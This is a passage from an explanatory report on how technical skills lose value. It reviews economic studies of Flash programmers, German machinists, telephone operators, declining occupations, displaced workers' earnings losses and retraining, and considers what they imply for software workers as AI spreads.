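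Choi and colleagues find that the most likely explanation is a larger starting premium for recent technical graduates. One reason may be that technical subjects now attract stronger students. Between 1992 and 2019, the share of graduates from the 100 most selective American colleges who majored in engineering or computer science rose from 12.6% to 20.2%. Recent graduates may also have learned more valuable skills, since more of them studied computing and fewer studied general, electrical or mechanical engineering. But starting premiums can also fall, and Revelio Labs' *what you study matters more than where you study* puts the first-year premium for computer science majors at about $27,000, after more than a decade above $40,000. A snapshot that includes graduates with these lower starting premiums would tend to understate any fade.

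The new results count heavily against the claim that technical graduates' pay falls back towards everyone else's. But they do not show that technical skills last as long as other skills, because pay growth reflects both the skills people gain and the value their existing skills lose. Engineers' skills may lose more value each year while engineers also learn more. Deming and Noray rule this out in their model by assuming that a person learns at the same rate in every career, and they say in their working paper that they had no data to measure differences in learning rates. Choi and colleagues accept that skills change much faster in technical jobs, but they could not test whether obsolescence pushes people out of those jobs because their earnings records don't include occupations.

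### Skill change since 2019

More recent job ads suggest that skill requirements are changing faster. Lightcast's *With Job Skills Evolving Faster than Ever* (2025) found that 32% of the skills required for the average American job changed between 2021 and 2024. In the fastest-changing quarter of occupations, the figure was 75%, and STEM jobs led the change. Lightcast, which sells labour-market data, also says these three years brought almost as much change as the previous five, which would make the yearly pace up to two-thirds faster.

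The 32% is not a reliable depreciation rate, because a skill can disappear from ads when employers start to take it for granted, and a worker whose job has gained a new requirement may still use all their old skills. The same caution applies to the half-life it implies, which is a little over five years (about 12% a year, if spread evenly over three years) and close to the popular claim about skills in general. Lightcast's percentages also use a different scale from Deming and Noray's scores, so comparing them can't show how much faster computing jobs are changing now than before 2019.

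Demand for some of the newest skills is growing quickly from a very low level. According to Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index*, the share of job ads asking for skills with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, rose almost fourfold, from 0.06% in 2024 to 0.23% in 2025.

Lightcast's *Emerging skills in AI jobs* compares job ads from January 2022 and April 2026 that mention at least one AI skill. Many of the ten skills that grew most were not technical, and several involved working with people across an organisation. The requirements an engineer faces can therefore change a lot even if none of their technical skills have lost value.

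## What happened when a tool or an occupation was replaced

Job ads show when employers stop asking for a skill, but not what happens to the people who have it. Economists have followed those people in a few cases where the cause and date of the change are fairly clear. The cases range from a single piece of software to a group of occupations that employed about one in eight Swedish workers. Average losses were mostly modest, well below those that follow a mass layoff, largely because people could move into similar work that was still in demand. Software workers may find that harder if AI takes on the similar work too.

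### Adobe Flash

Adobe Flash was a set of tools for making games, advertisements and interactive websites. It had its own programming language and took months or years to learn. In April 2010, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, announced in an open letter that iPhones and iPads would not support Flash.

*The Death of a Technical Skill* (Horton and Tambe, 2020) follows Flash programmers on an online marketplace where employers post projects and freelancers apply. Flash openings fell by more than 80% between 2010 and 2015, but hourly pay for Flash work kept pace with pay for PHP, a common web programming language, and each Flash opening drew about as many applicants as before.

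Pay held up because programmers left Flash about as fast as the work declined. Soon more people were leaving Flash than starting in it, even though the marketplace was growing quickly. Those who stayed went from about 40 hours of Flash work a month to nearly 60.

To see how individuals fared, Horton and Tambe matched 1,397 freelancers who had done Flash projects with 1,342 who had not but who had similar earnings, hours and time on the site. After Apple's announcement, the Flash group's average hourly pay across all their work did not fall relative to the others. Their hours fell by about 10%, and by an estimated 20% for someone who had worked only in Flash. The 20% is partly an extrapolation, because half of the group had spent less than about 13% of their hours on Flash. Unless the Flash freelancers made up the lost hours elsewhere, they lost income that would not show up in hourly wages.

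Many of these programmers already had other skills. Past Flash work also raised their pay on non-Flash projects about two-thirds as much as past non-Flash work did, so a lot of what they had learned was still useful. About eight months after the announcement, they began applying for jobs that had less in common with their earlier projects. The most specialised programmers made the largest shift and sent about 10% more applications.

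Older programmers lost both pay and hours, while younger ones had modest pay gains and increasingly asked for more money to work with Flash. Horton and Tambe explain the difference by treating what people learn on a job as part of their pay, much as Rosen did. A year of Flash work in 2008 paid a wage and built a skill that would earn money later, but by 2012 learning Flash added little to future earnings.

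Their model makes this precise. People work for two periods, and a beginner in any skill produces a fraction y of what an experienced worker does. Everyone knows that Flash work will disappear after the coming period, so anyone who starts in Flash now will have to begin again in another skill. Flash must therefore pay beginners more:

Flash wage / wage in other skills = 1 + β(1 − y)/y

Here β is the weight people give to pay in the second period. If beginners are 80% as productive as experienced workers and β is 0.9, Flash work has to pay 22.5% more than other skills to attract them. An experienced Flash programmer in the last period of a career has no future pay to consider. They would earn a beginner's 80% of the going wage if they switched, so they will stay in Flash for anything above that.

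In this model, pay for a declining skill can rise when demand falls a little, but it always drops if demand falls by more than half within one period. Horton and Tambe think Flash fits the case of a small fall, even though more than 80% of openings disappeared. This is probably because the decline took five years and people were leaving throughout. A sudden fall of the same size might well have cut pay.

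Employers therefore can't expect to save money by keeping an old technology. *The death of a technical skill* (Horton and Tambe, 2025, the published version) suggests that employers match older workers with older systems, since those workers mind less that the skill has no future. Some old skills stay well paid for years, and *The Case for Technological Reskilling* (MIT IDE, 2020) gives the programming language COBOL as an example. *From Mainframes to Machine Learning* (Agrawal, Kim and Tambe, 2026) found that skill gaps are large when a technology is new, shrink as firms and workers adjust, and grow again once the technology is old.

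Flash also shows how hard it is to estimate a depreciation rate for skill in a single tool. The rate is zero when measured by hourly pay, but about 28% a year when measured by the fall in job openings. Neither figure is right by itself, because the skill's value depended on both the pay and the chance of finding work at that pay.

### Computer-controlled machine tools in Germany

Unlike Flash programmers, who were leaving a dying technology, German machining workers had an occupation that survived. These workers, who make precision metal parts, still fell behind newcomers with better training. Until the mid-1980s, they drilled, turned or milled metal on separate manual machines. Computer numerical control (CNC) then combined these processes in one machine that the operator had to program. In 1987, Germany introduced a new apprenticeship curriculum that required at least eight weeks of CNC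 programming and another 26 weeks of work on non-manual machines. The first apprentices to complete it entered the labour market in 1991.

Janssen and Mohrenweiser (2018), in *The Shelf Life of Incumbent Workers during Accelerating Technological Change*, followed 9,075 machining workers who qualified between 1984 and 1989, under the old curriculum. They compared them with 10,846 metal mechanics who trained in the same firms and qualified in the same years, but assembled parts and did not use CNC machines. The two groups earned almost the same until 1991. The machining workers' earnings then fell behind and had still not caught up in 2010, when the data end.

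Their daily pay was about 3% lower on average. The gap was about 5% for those who qualified in 1984 and 2% for those who qualified in 1989, perhaps because some of the later group had already learned a little CNC. Over nearly two decades, the average worker lost a total of about 70% of a year's earnings, with later losses discounted at 5% a year.

Very little of this came from unemployment, which rose by at most two percentage points and only briefly. Most came from slower wage growth. The older-trained workers became about 10 percentage points less likely to stay in their occupation, and 7 points less likely even among those who stayed with the firm that had trained them. They also became 5 points less likely to hold the qualification needed to become a foreman, which is a large drop because only about 16% of them ever earned it.

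These workers were mostly in their twenties, with decades left to benefit from learning CNC. Janssen and Mohrenweiser suggest that the training cost too much for people already earning a full wage, and that firms found it cheaper to hire the new graduates. A rough calculation supports this. The new apprentices spent at least 34 weeks on programming and non-manual machines, and 70% of a year's earnings is about 36 weeks of pay. A worker who took 34 weeks off without pay to catch up would have roughly broken even.

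By the late 1990s, better software had made CNC programming much simpler, yet the pay gap remained. Lacking a skill for a few years can evidently do lasting damage to a worker's pay if firms choose whom to promote during those years.

The mechanics may be an imperfect comparison, since they could have gained from working in firms that became more productive. But the results were similar when Janssen and Mohrenweiser used mechanics from firms that did not train machining workers. Machining workers who qualified after the reform did not fall behind the mechanics, so the occupation as a whole was not in decline. The effect of the new graduates is harder to separate from the effect of the new machines, because CNC was still spreading through German industry when the graduates arrived.

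The pattern also appears outside metalworking. Lipowski, Salomons and Zierahn (2025) studied updates to German training curricula and found that workers with updated skills earned more than those with outdated ones, while wages fell for older workers already in the occupation.

### Telephone operators

CNC machines still needed skilled operators, but automatic telephone exchanges took over the main task of telephone operators, which was connecting calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920, about 2% of working women in the United States did this work, including about 4% of young, white, American-born working women. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, had begun installing mechanical switches in 1919, which let callers connect themselves by turning a dial. It converted one exchange at a time, and each changeover took only a few minutes.

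Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used company archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to date each city's change from manual to mechanical telephone switching. They focused on cities of up to 100,000 people, which usually converted all at once. In these cities, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as telephone operators fell by 50% to 80% immediately after the change.

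Most operators changed their names when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to trace about 27,000 existing operators from one census to the next. They compared these women with similar working women in the same neighbourhoods and with operators in cities that had not converted. Ten years later, women who had been operators in converted cities were less likely to still be operators and less likely to be working at all. Those still working were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Some had found other jobs in the telephone industry, but others, especially the older ones, had left the workforce.

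Many operators would have left even without automation. Turnover was as high as 40% a year, according to AT&T's internal memos, and many women of the time stopped paid work as they got older. This limits the average effect and means the loss fell mainly on the women who would have made a career of the job.

The women who reached working age after the changeover did much better, and were as likely to be employed as earlier cohorts had been. Some became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, and others took lower-paid jobs such as serving food. The limited wage data show no sign that pay fell in these occupations. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. This adjustment was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places where the Great Depression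 had reduced demand.

A city's employment figures could therefore look healthy while its former operators were doing badly. Some operator work also remained. Companies still needed people to handle long-distance, information and emergency calls, and they wanted more experienced operators for these calls because they were more complex.

### Slow decline in Swedish occupations

*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest of these studies, covering dozens of occupations, including typists, machine fitters and seamstresses. It followed about 877,000 Swedes who were employed and aged 25 to 36 in 1985. An occupation counted as declining if its American counterpart lost more than a quarter of its jobs between 1984 and 2016. Thirteen percent of Swedish employees worked in such occupations in 1985. To concentrate on declines that people had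 not expected, the study also accounted for official American job forecasts from the mid-1980s.

Edin and colleagues found that people who started in a declining occupation earned about 5% less in total from 1986 to 2013 than similar workers in other occupations. The loss was about 2% when the comparison included only people in similar occupations and industries. The lower figure may understate the loss, because similar occupations tend to decline together, which leaves less of a difference to measure.

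Edin and colleagues regard 2–5% as an upper limit on the loss, since workers in other occupations probably gained from new technology. That limit may be slightly too low, because people leaving a declining job often move to a closely related one and could push down pay there, which would hide part of the loss. When they excluded occupational groups that contained both declining and other jobs, the estimate rose to 3–6%. Declines they could link to technology cost workers about as much as other declines did.

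The lowest-paid third of workers within each declining occupation lost 8–11% of their earnings and more than a year of work. A simple model of job choice predicts the opposite. If typing jobs disappear and typists can freely become cashiers, the best typists should lose the most, because they are giving up their greatest strength. Edin and colleagues could explain the results only by assuming that people take longer to find a new job if they would be worse at it. A poor typist who would also make a poor cashier may then spend a long time out of work.

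Workers aged 37 to 48 in 1985 lost about as much as the younger group, partly because some retired early. Those aged 49 to 60 lost less, probably because most had retired before much of the decline had happened.

People can also lose future pay while keeping their jobs, if the usual route to a better one closes. *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) used 18 million American CVs to estimate what workers could expect to earn over a career, given their occupation and where they lived. One more industrial robot per 1,000 workers lowered this figure by about 1.5%, or $3,360. Two-thirds of the loss came from lower wages, and one-third from a smaller chance of moving into a better-paid occupation. Workers with 6 to 20 years of experience lost the most. The study infers the number of robots in each area from its mix of industries, so the estimate is less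 direct than those for Flash or the telephone exchanges.

### What kept losses small

The German machining workers' losses were quite close to the Swedish 2–5%, although the studies report them in different units. The German figure looks much larger because it is given as 70% of a single year's earnings. Spread over the same 19 years and discounted in the same way, it comes to about 5.5% of what the workers would have earned if their pay had stayed at its 1990 level. Pay would normally have grown, so the true share is lower.

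| Case | Change in demand | Average loss | Who lost most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash programmers | Openings down more than 80% in five years | No fall in hourly pay, 10–20% fewer hours | Older programmers |
| German machining workers | Occupation survived, but manual training became outdated | Up to about 5.5% of earnings over 19 years | Those who had trained earliest |
| Telephone operators | 50–80% fewer young operators straight after the changeover | Lower-paid work or no work ten years later | Women who would have stayed in the job |
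| Swedish workers | Employment 18–33% lower after 28 years than in other occupations | 2–5% of earnings over 28 years | The lowest-paid third |

The speed of a decline matters most relative to how quickly people leave the occupation anyway. By 2013, 29% of the Swedish workers were still in their 1985 occupation, so roughly 4% had left each year. Employment in the declining occupations fell behind by only about 1% a year, and employers could manage most of that by hiring fewer people. A telephone exchange that needed far fewer operators from one day to the next could not do the same, even with turnover of 40% a year.

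Even a slow decline harms people whose skills are of little use elsewhere. Flash programmers could carry over perhaps two-thirds of the value of their experience, and they mostly kept their hourly pay. German machining workers kept their knowledge of metal and tools but lacked a specific skill that took most of a year to acquire. The telephone operators' case is harder to explain. Their job required legible handwriting, quick arithmetic and courtesy, which are also useful in office work. Office work was growing, but mainly younger women got the jobs. Employers may have preferred to hire beginners, or the former operators may have been unwilling to start again at the bottom.

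Growth in similar work probably explains why the younger women did so well. It also helped the Flash programmers, who were a small group in a large and expanding market for web development. Horton and Tambe assume in their model that the market for other skills is so large that people arriving from Flash don't affect its wages.

The evidence on age is less consistent. Older Flash programmers and telephone operators did worse than younger ones, but the machining workers lost a lot in their twenties, and robots in the United States did the most harm to people in mid-career. All these groups had already invested in the old way of working. Age makes this worse by leaving less time to benefit from learning something new. But people close to retirement may escape most of the loss, as the oldest Swedish workers did.

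### Which case AI and software resemble

When a company replaces one programming framework with another, its developers are in much the same position as the Flash programmers. AI is different because it can write code in both frameworks.

The German machine tools are probably the closest match for developers who tell an AI system what to build and then check the result. The occupation continues, but workers program and correct a machine instead of doing the task by hand. Developers have an advantage over the machining workers because they can try an AI coding tool at their own desks instead of spending months at a training centre. The telephone exchange is a closer match for developers whose job was mainly to turn other people's detailed instructions into code. People may be left with only the harder cases, and those may go to the most experienced.

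Feigenbaum and Gross point out that AI will affect different kinds of work in different ways, whereas the mechanical switch simply replaced operators. They expect most jobs at risk today to disappear less abruptly than the operators' jobs did. Edin and colleagues, by contrast, warn that rapid progress in machine learning could replace occupations faster than in their data, and that highly skilled professionals, whom earlier declines largely spared, could lose more because they have invested more in specialised skills.

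All four cases also look too reassuring as guides to AI, because in each of them most of the similar work was unaffected or growing. A Flash programmer could move to PHP or to HTML5, the technology that largely replaced Flash, and a young woman who could no longer become an operator could become a typist. AI affects web programming, mobile apps, testing and data analysis at the same time, as well as much of the office work that a former programmer might take up. It also reaches every city at once, whereas the Bell telephone network took almost 60 years to convert.

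In the Flash model, with y at 80%, an experienced programmer can always switch to other skills and earn 80% of the going wage there, so pay for the old skill won't fall below that. But if AI also cuts the wage in those other skills by 30%, the minimum drops to 56% of the original wage, and leaving the old skill quickly no longer gives much protection.

The loss would also be harder to measure. Each of these studies estimates a loss by comparing affected workers with others whose work changed less. If AI lowered the pay of Flash and PHP programmers by the same amount, a comparison between them would show no loss. Researchers would need to compare programmers with people in quite different work, such as nurses or electricians, whose pay can change for many other reasons.

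## What displaced workers lose and how much technology explains

Most workers in these cases left their old work gradually, and many could choose when to go. Displaced workers lose an established job through a closure, a layoff or the abolition of their position, so they can't choose when to leave. Five years after displacement, long-serving workers in the United States typically still earn about 15% less than similar workers. Several estimates attribute 40–50% of such earnings losses to changes in the worker's old occupation, but none of these estimates is a yearly rate of skill loss.

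### How economists measure the loss

Nobody can observe what displaced workers would have earned in their old jobs, so economists estimate it from similar workers who kept theirs. Most use a method that Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan applied in 1993 to workers in Pennsylvania. The method covers only people with long, steady employment, because their past pay is a good guide to what they would have earned. It also counts only job losses that coincide with a closure or mass layoff, because an employer who dismisses one person may be picking the least productive worker.

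Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers’ Long-Term Earnings Losses*, an earlier version of the Washington state study, followed this method using payroll records from 2002 to 2014. The displaced workers had spent at least six years with one employer. They left between 2008 and 2010, within a year of a mass layoff that cut the employer's workforce by at least 30%. The study compared 3,032 of them with 13,290 people who had equally long service and stayed with the same employer until the end of 2014. In simplified form, the model is:

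pay of worker i in quarter t = usual pay of worker i + effect of quarter t + controls + δₖ

For displaced workers, δₖ is the gap in pay k quarters before or after the job loss. The model includes each worker's usual pay to remove permanent differences between people, and an effect for each quarter to remove changes that affected everyone. Running the same model separately on hours and hourly pay shows how much each contributes to the loss.

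Earnings typically dip shortly before the layoff, drop sharply when it happens and then partly recover. *The consequences of job displacement for U.S. workers* (Bahn and Sanchez Cumming, 2021) reports that earnings in Washington fell to about half their earlier level in the first few months. Five years later, displaced workers still earned 16% less than the comparison group. Lachowska and colleagues describe this as similar to the losses that Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found in Pennsylvania in the 1980s and that Davis and von Wachter found nationwide between 1980 and 2005.

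The gap can last for much of a career. Bahn and Sanchez Cumming also describe research finding that men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in the early 1980s earned 30% less at first and still earned 20% less after 15 to 20 years. The size of the loss also depends on the economy. Davis and von Wachter found that men lost twice as much in earnings if they were laid off when unemployment was above 8% as when it was below 6%. Workers' skills were probably not that much more outdated in the bad years, so much of the loss must have other causes.

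The Washington comparison group probably makes the loss look too large. Its members all kept the same job for another seven years, whereas some of the displaced workers would have quit or lost their jobs later anyway. But the study left out anyone who went a whole calendar year without recorded earnings, which makes the loss look smaller.

### Lost matches between workers and employers

In the first year, almost all of the Washington loss came from working fewer hours. After five years, fewer hours accounted for about 7 percentage points of the 16% gap (45%) and lower hourly pay for about 9 (55%).

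Lachowska and colleagues estimated each employer's general pay level and found that displaced workers' moves to lower-paying employers explained only 11% of their lost earnings and 25% of the fall in their hourly pay. Workers displaced from low-paying employers tended to move to better-paying ones, yet they also suffered large losses.

Lost matches explain more than half of the fall in the published version, but they are harder to interpret. A match effect is the part of someone's pay left after accounting for what that person usually earns and what the employer usually pays. Suppose a developer would earn $100,000 at an average employer and works for one that pays 10% above average. The expected salary is $110,000, so if the developer earns $125,000, the match effect is $15,000.

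The job may suit this developer unusually well, or the developer may know the company's systems better than anyone else. Payroll records do not show which is true. The $15,000 could also be pay for a skill that this company still uses but other employers no longer want.

### New requirements in the old occupation

Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. They use the same job-ad data as Deming and Noray but count only computer and software requirements. An occupation's score is the change in the share of its ads that list such a requirement, so a rise from 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2017 would give a score of 0.20. The average score for laid-off workers in one of their samples was 0.17.

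Their explanation is that people can keep a job while falling behind the skills their occupation requires. Architects had the largest increase in computer requirements. An architect who draws by hand might do well for years at a firm that still works that way, while every other firm starts to require design software. If the firm closes, the architect may have to take a lower-paid job in another occupation. That pay cut would come long after the market value of hand drawing fell.

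The evidence in their *Online Appendix* (Braxton and Taska, 2022) mostly fits this explanation. It covers 6,742 displaced workers who had found new jobs. Workers displaced from occupations where computer requirements had risen by one standard deviation more lost about 3.4% more of their earnings and were 14.6 percentage points more likely to move to a lower-paid occupation. The second effect is large, given that about a third of all displaced workers made such a move. Among the most exposed workers who changed occupation, nearly 80% went to one with lower computer requirements, compared with 30% of the least exposed.

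The additional loss was as large for people who found work within seven weeks as for those who took longer. Few people forget much in seven weeks, so the loss probably came mainly from skills that were out of date before they lost their jobs, rather than from disuse. Rising requirements for social or manual skills brought no additional loss. Using newspaper ads, Braxton and Taska found a similar but smaller effect, about 1.3% per standard deviation, among people displaced between 1982 and 2000.

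Unlike telephone operating, the exposed occupations were not shrinking. Their average pay grew faster than pay elsewhere, and their workers were no more likely to be displaced. An occupation can therefore be doing well even though some of its workers would struggle to be hired again if they lost their jobs.

The 45% figure comes from a mathematical model of the labour market that Braxton and Taska fitted to American data. In the model, losing a job lowers earnings by 7.63%. Without technological change the loss is 4.16%, which gives:

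technology's share = (7.63 − 4.16) / 7.63 ≈ 45%

Removing the value of experience in a particular occupation as well reduces the loss to 1.53%, so it accounts for about 34% of the total. The last 20% comes from losing the better pay terms that workers had gained by changing jobs. The shares might change if Braxton and Taska removed the causes in a different order. Also, 45% of a 7.63% loss is only about 3.5% of earnings. The total loss in the model is roughly half of what the Washington workers lost, probably in part because those workers had all been with their employers for at least six years.

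Earnings records give a similar share without the model. Braxton and Taska followed about 8,000 people who were on layoff at some point between 2007 and 2015. Over five years, those from an occupation with average technological change lost about $40,900, compared with $24,700 for those from an occupation with no change. The difference is 40% of the larger loss. Comparing losses in dollars probably overstates the effect of technology, because computer requirements rose least in jobs such as driving and food service, where people have less pay to lose. The 3.4% estimate avoids this problem because it measures losses as a share of earnings.

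### Can both explanations be right?

Lost matches and technological change can explain the same fall in pay. If the architect who draws by hand loses a well-paid job and takes a worse one, the Washington model counts a lost match, because it includes employers and industries but not occupations. Braxton and Taska's model has no match effects, so it attributes the loss to technology, lost experience or worse pay terms. Adding "more than half" to 45% would therefore count some losses twice.

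The explanations differ in what they imply for an architect who has learned the new software and finds another architecture job. Technological change should not lower this person's pay, but losing a good match with an employer still would. Testing this requires data on both employers and occupations. American earnings records don't include occupations, so Braxton and Taska had to link them to a household survey.

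German records include both. Ivanov (2024), in *This Job Ain’t What It Used to Be*, a preliminary draft, used them to follow 14,527 workers whose workplaces closed between 1979 and 2010. Instead of job ads, Ivanov used a large survey in which workers chose their main task from a list of 11. The measure of change compares the mix of main tasks in an occupation when a worker entered it with the mix just before the closure:

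task change = 1 − Σ qⱼq′ⱼ / √(Σ qⱼ² × Σ q′ⱼ²)

Here qⱼ is the share of workers whose main task was j at the start and q′ⱼ is the share at the end. The result is 0 if the mix stayed the same and 1 if the old tasks disappeared. It averaged 0.013 for the quarter of workers with the most change. In an occupation with only two tasks, a shift from an 80/20 split to 70/30 would give about the same value, so even these occupations had not been transformed.

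Workers in the most changed occupations were older and had been in them longer, which alone could explain larger losses. To correct for this, Ivanov measured how much earnings diverged between more and less exposed workers who kept their jobs. Subtracting that divergence from the one among displaced workers leaves the additional earnings lost when someone loses a job in a changed occupation.

The most exposed quarter of workers lost about €4,400 a year more than the least exposed quarter, in 1995 prices and averaged over six years, which made their loss 91% larger. For the half of workers in between, the additional loss was about €2,100 a year, or 44%. Controlling for how much each worker generally earned and each employer generally paid made the estimates somewhat larger, so the differences don't arise because exposed workers came from better-paying employers. The loss of a good match between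 worker and employer could still explain some of the differences.

About half of the additional earnings loss in Germany arose because fewer of the exposed workers found new jobs. Those who did find work lost about an additional €1,900 a year. In Braxton and Taska's data, by contrast, technological change had no effect on how long people were out of work or whether they were employed again. German wages may adjust less easily, in which case outdated skills would lead to unemployment more often than to lower pay.

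When Ivanov instead measured task change over the same ten-year period for everyone, the effect on earnings was smaller and the effect on employment largely disappeared. The main estimate may therefore partly reflect what happens to people who have spent a very long time in one occupation.

### Who loses most

Workers' losses vary widely around the average. In *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, Athey, Simon and colleagues (2024) studied Swedish workers whose workplaces closed. They used a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits workers into groups whose losses differ as much as possible, then tested its predictions on workers left out of the training data.

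On average, Swedish workers lost 24% of their earnings in the year after their workplace closed, and about a third of that loss remained after ten years. First-year losses were 6% for the least affected tenth and almost 50% for the worst-affected tenth, who lost a total of two years' earnings over seven years. Losses varied about as much among people from the same workplace as between workplaces.

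Age and education were two of the best predictors of how much workers lost. Losses grew with age, especially after 50, and were smaller for people with more schooling. They were also larger in manufacturing and in thinly populated areas. Athey and colleagues found that a government that could use only two facts to decide whom to help should choose older workers in routine jobs. Even so, in almost every group of workers with similar age and schooling, the worst-affected quarter lost more than 30% and the least-affected quarter lost less than 20%.

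Before the closure, the worst-affected workers were already earning less than others, and their relative pay was falling. The lowest-paid workers also lost most in the Swedish study of declining occupations. Young, well-educated people outside manufacturing recovered with very small losses.

It is less clear whether technological change itself harms older workers more. In Germany, high task change added about €4,900 to the annual losses of workers aged 41 or over and €2,000 to those of younger workers. In the United States, a given rise in computer requirements increased losses by almost the same percentage for people aged 25 to 44 as for those aged 45 to 65. The American sample includes only people who found new jobs, so it misses older workers who never did.

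### The Goldman Sachs estimate

In April 2026, Goldman Sachs published an estimate of what workers lose when technology eliminates their jobs. *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank's economists, Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, used surveys that followed more than 20,000 Americans, some born in the 1950s and 1960s and others in the 1980s. They identified the occupations in which technology had reduced employment most in each decade since 1980 and tracked people who lost jobs in them.

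Over the ten years after losing their jobs, these workers' real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never been displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. They took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find a new job, and their new jobs tended to be more routine. The effects were worse in recessions.

Wallace's *Losing your job to AI doesn't just lead to unemployment* describes the 10 points as a gap in earnings levels after ten years, which is slightly different from a gap in earnings growth. If one group's earnings grow by 30% and another's by 20% from the same starting point, the second group ends up 7.7% behind. Either way, the gap is smaller than the Washington gap, which may be because the bank's sample was not limited to people with long service at one employer.

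Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as other workers displaced by technology, because they changed occupations more readily and moved into more analytical roles. The bank's economists see this as a reason to worry less about new graduates. That conclusion depends on analytical roles still being available, and AI can now do much of the analytical work.

The Goldman Sachs figures imply that technology accounts for about half of the loss, which is close to the other estimates:

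| Estimate | Loss with technological change | Loss with little or none | Technology's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braxton and Taska, model | 7.6% of earnings | 4.2% | 45% |
| Braxton and Taska, earnings records | $40,900 over five years | $24,700 | 40% |
| Ivanov, most exposed quarter | About €9,200 a year | About €4,800 | 48% |
| Goldman Sachs | Nearly 10 points less growth over ten years | About 5 points | About half |

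The agreement is partly a coincidence, since the studies define technological change differently. Goldman Sachs looked at occupations that lost jobs, while the occupations Braxton and Taska counted as exposed did not shrink on average. Ivanov's figure applies only to the most exposed quarter of workers, and for the middle half the share is about 31%. Still, the results strongly suggest that technology explains a sizable part of the cost of losing a job, but not nearly all of it.

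### Why these losses are not yearly depreciation rates

If a skill loses value at a constant rate, the gap between its holder and everyone else should grow over time. After a layoff, however, the gap is largest at the start. Displaced workers in Sweden had an average loss of 24% after one year and about 8% after ten. Dividing each loss by the number of years since the layoff would give annual depreciation rates of 24% and about 0.8% for the same workers.

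These figures include lost seniority and months without pay as well as lost job matches. A slump in the local economy also makes it harder to find a job that pays as well. Athey and colleagues found that losses were greatest in places with high unemployment and declining industries. An engineer laid off in a small town during a recession could lose far more than one with the same skills laid off in a large city during a boom.

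The part of the loss due to technology built up over an unknown number of years before the layoff, so it is not a yearly rate. The most exposed workers in Ivanov's study had been in their occupations for an average of 14 years. Among those who found work, the additional loss was about 5% of their previous earnings. Spread over 14 years, this would be about 0.35% a year, but that figure excludes workers who did not find work and any loss of skill unrelated to changes in the occupation's main tasks.

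These estimates can also miss obsolescence among workers who kept their jobs. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, matched patent text to job task descriptions and found that labour-saving technology lowers the earnings of exposed workers. Some of these workers may be in the comparison groups for these estimates.

These estimates are better suited to calculating what outdated skills cost someone who might be laid off. In Braxton and Taska's earnings records, average technological change added about $16,200, or roughly a third of a year's pay, to laid-off workers' five-year earnings loss. A worker with a 3% chance of being laid off each year would therefore face an expected cost of about 1% of yearly pay, and a worker with a 10% chance would face about 3.4%, even if their current employer never cut their wages.

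## How much retraining recovers

The largest recent experiment on public training courses in the United States found no gain in earnings, although it could easily have missed one. A full year of technical courses at a community college looks much better, and might recover 40% to 75% of the pay a displaced man typically loses and most or all of what a displaced woman loses. Few people in these studies earned close to a software engineer's salary, and a software engineer would give up far more income than they did by going back to school.

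### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

About 70% of recent participants in the main US programme for job seekers had work within a year of leaving (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026, *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*). But 84% of the participants in that study were unemployed when they joined, and many would have found jobs without help.

Comparing pay before and after retraining can also overstate the benefit. A worker who normally earns $10,000 a quarter might drop to $8,000 when the employer cuts hours, then earn $9,500 after taking a course. The course would seem to have added $1,500, even if pay would have recovered to $9,500 without it. Economists call this fall in earnings before training the Ashenfelter dip, after Orley Ashenfelter.

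People who enrol also differ from those who don't. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (*Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, 2005) studied 65,000 workers who lost jobs in Washington state between 1990 and 1994. About 15% completed at least one community-college course around that time. These workers had more education than the rest but had earned about the same, so something not in the records was probably holding their pay down. Some may have enrolled because their job search was going badly, which would make training look less effective than it is, while others may have been unusually determined, which would make it look more effective.

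### The Workforce Investment Act experiment

Random assignment removes these differences. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017) reports on an experiment with services under the Workforce Investment Act, which then governed most federal training for job seekers. Between 2011 and 2013, Mathematica, a research firm, and its partners randomly assigned more than 34,000 people in 28 areas to one of three groups. The first group could use basic services such as job listings, the second could also get one-to-one help from staff, and the third could get both and apply for funded training.

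Over the next 30 months, people who could apply for training earned no more than those who could get only staff help and basic services. They earned slightly less at first, while more of them were on courses, and then caught up. Only 41% of those who trained for a specific occupation found a job in it, about the same as the 38% among those who trained without access to the programme's training money.

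However, 41% of the people who could not get this funding found training elsewhere, compared with 50% of those who could, so the experiment measured the effect of training an additional 9% of people. If a course raised a trainee's pay by $1,000 a quarter, average pay in the two groups would differ by only $90, or about 2%. Mathematica therefore calls the evidence on training inconclusive.

Staff help raised earnings by about $3,300 over three years according to employment records, and by $7,100 over 30 months according to surveys. The effect is surprisingly large, since people offered staff help got on average only 27 more minutes of one-to-one help than people offered only basic services. They also took more assessments, attended more workshops, and were more likely to gain a qualification.

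The experiment took place when unemployment was about 8% and training budgets were unusually low. A typical course lasted about five months, and 77% of participants had no more than a high-school education, so the experiment is weak evidence about longer courses or people with degrees.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance is a federal programme for workers who lose jobs because of imports or offshoring. It pays about $10,000 a year for two years of training, plus about $15,000 a year in extended unemployment benefit while the worker trains. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) compared participants with similar people who claimed only ordinary unemployment benefit, and found that the programme had little effect on whether participants were in work or education.

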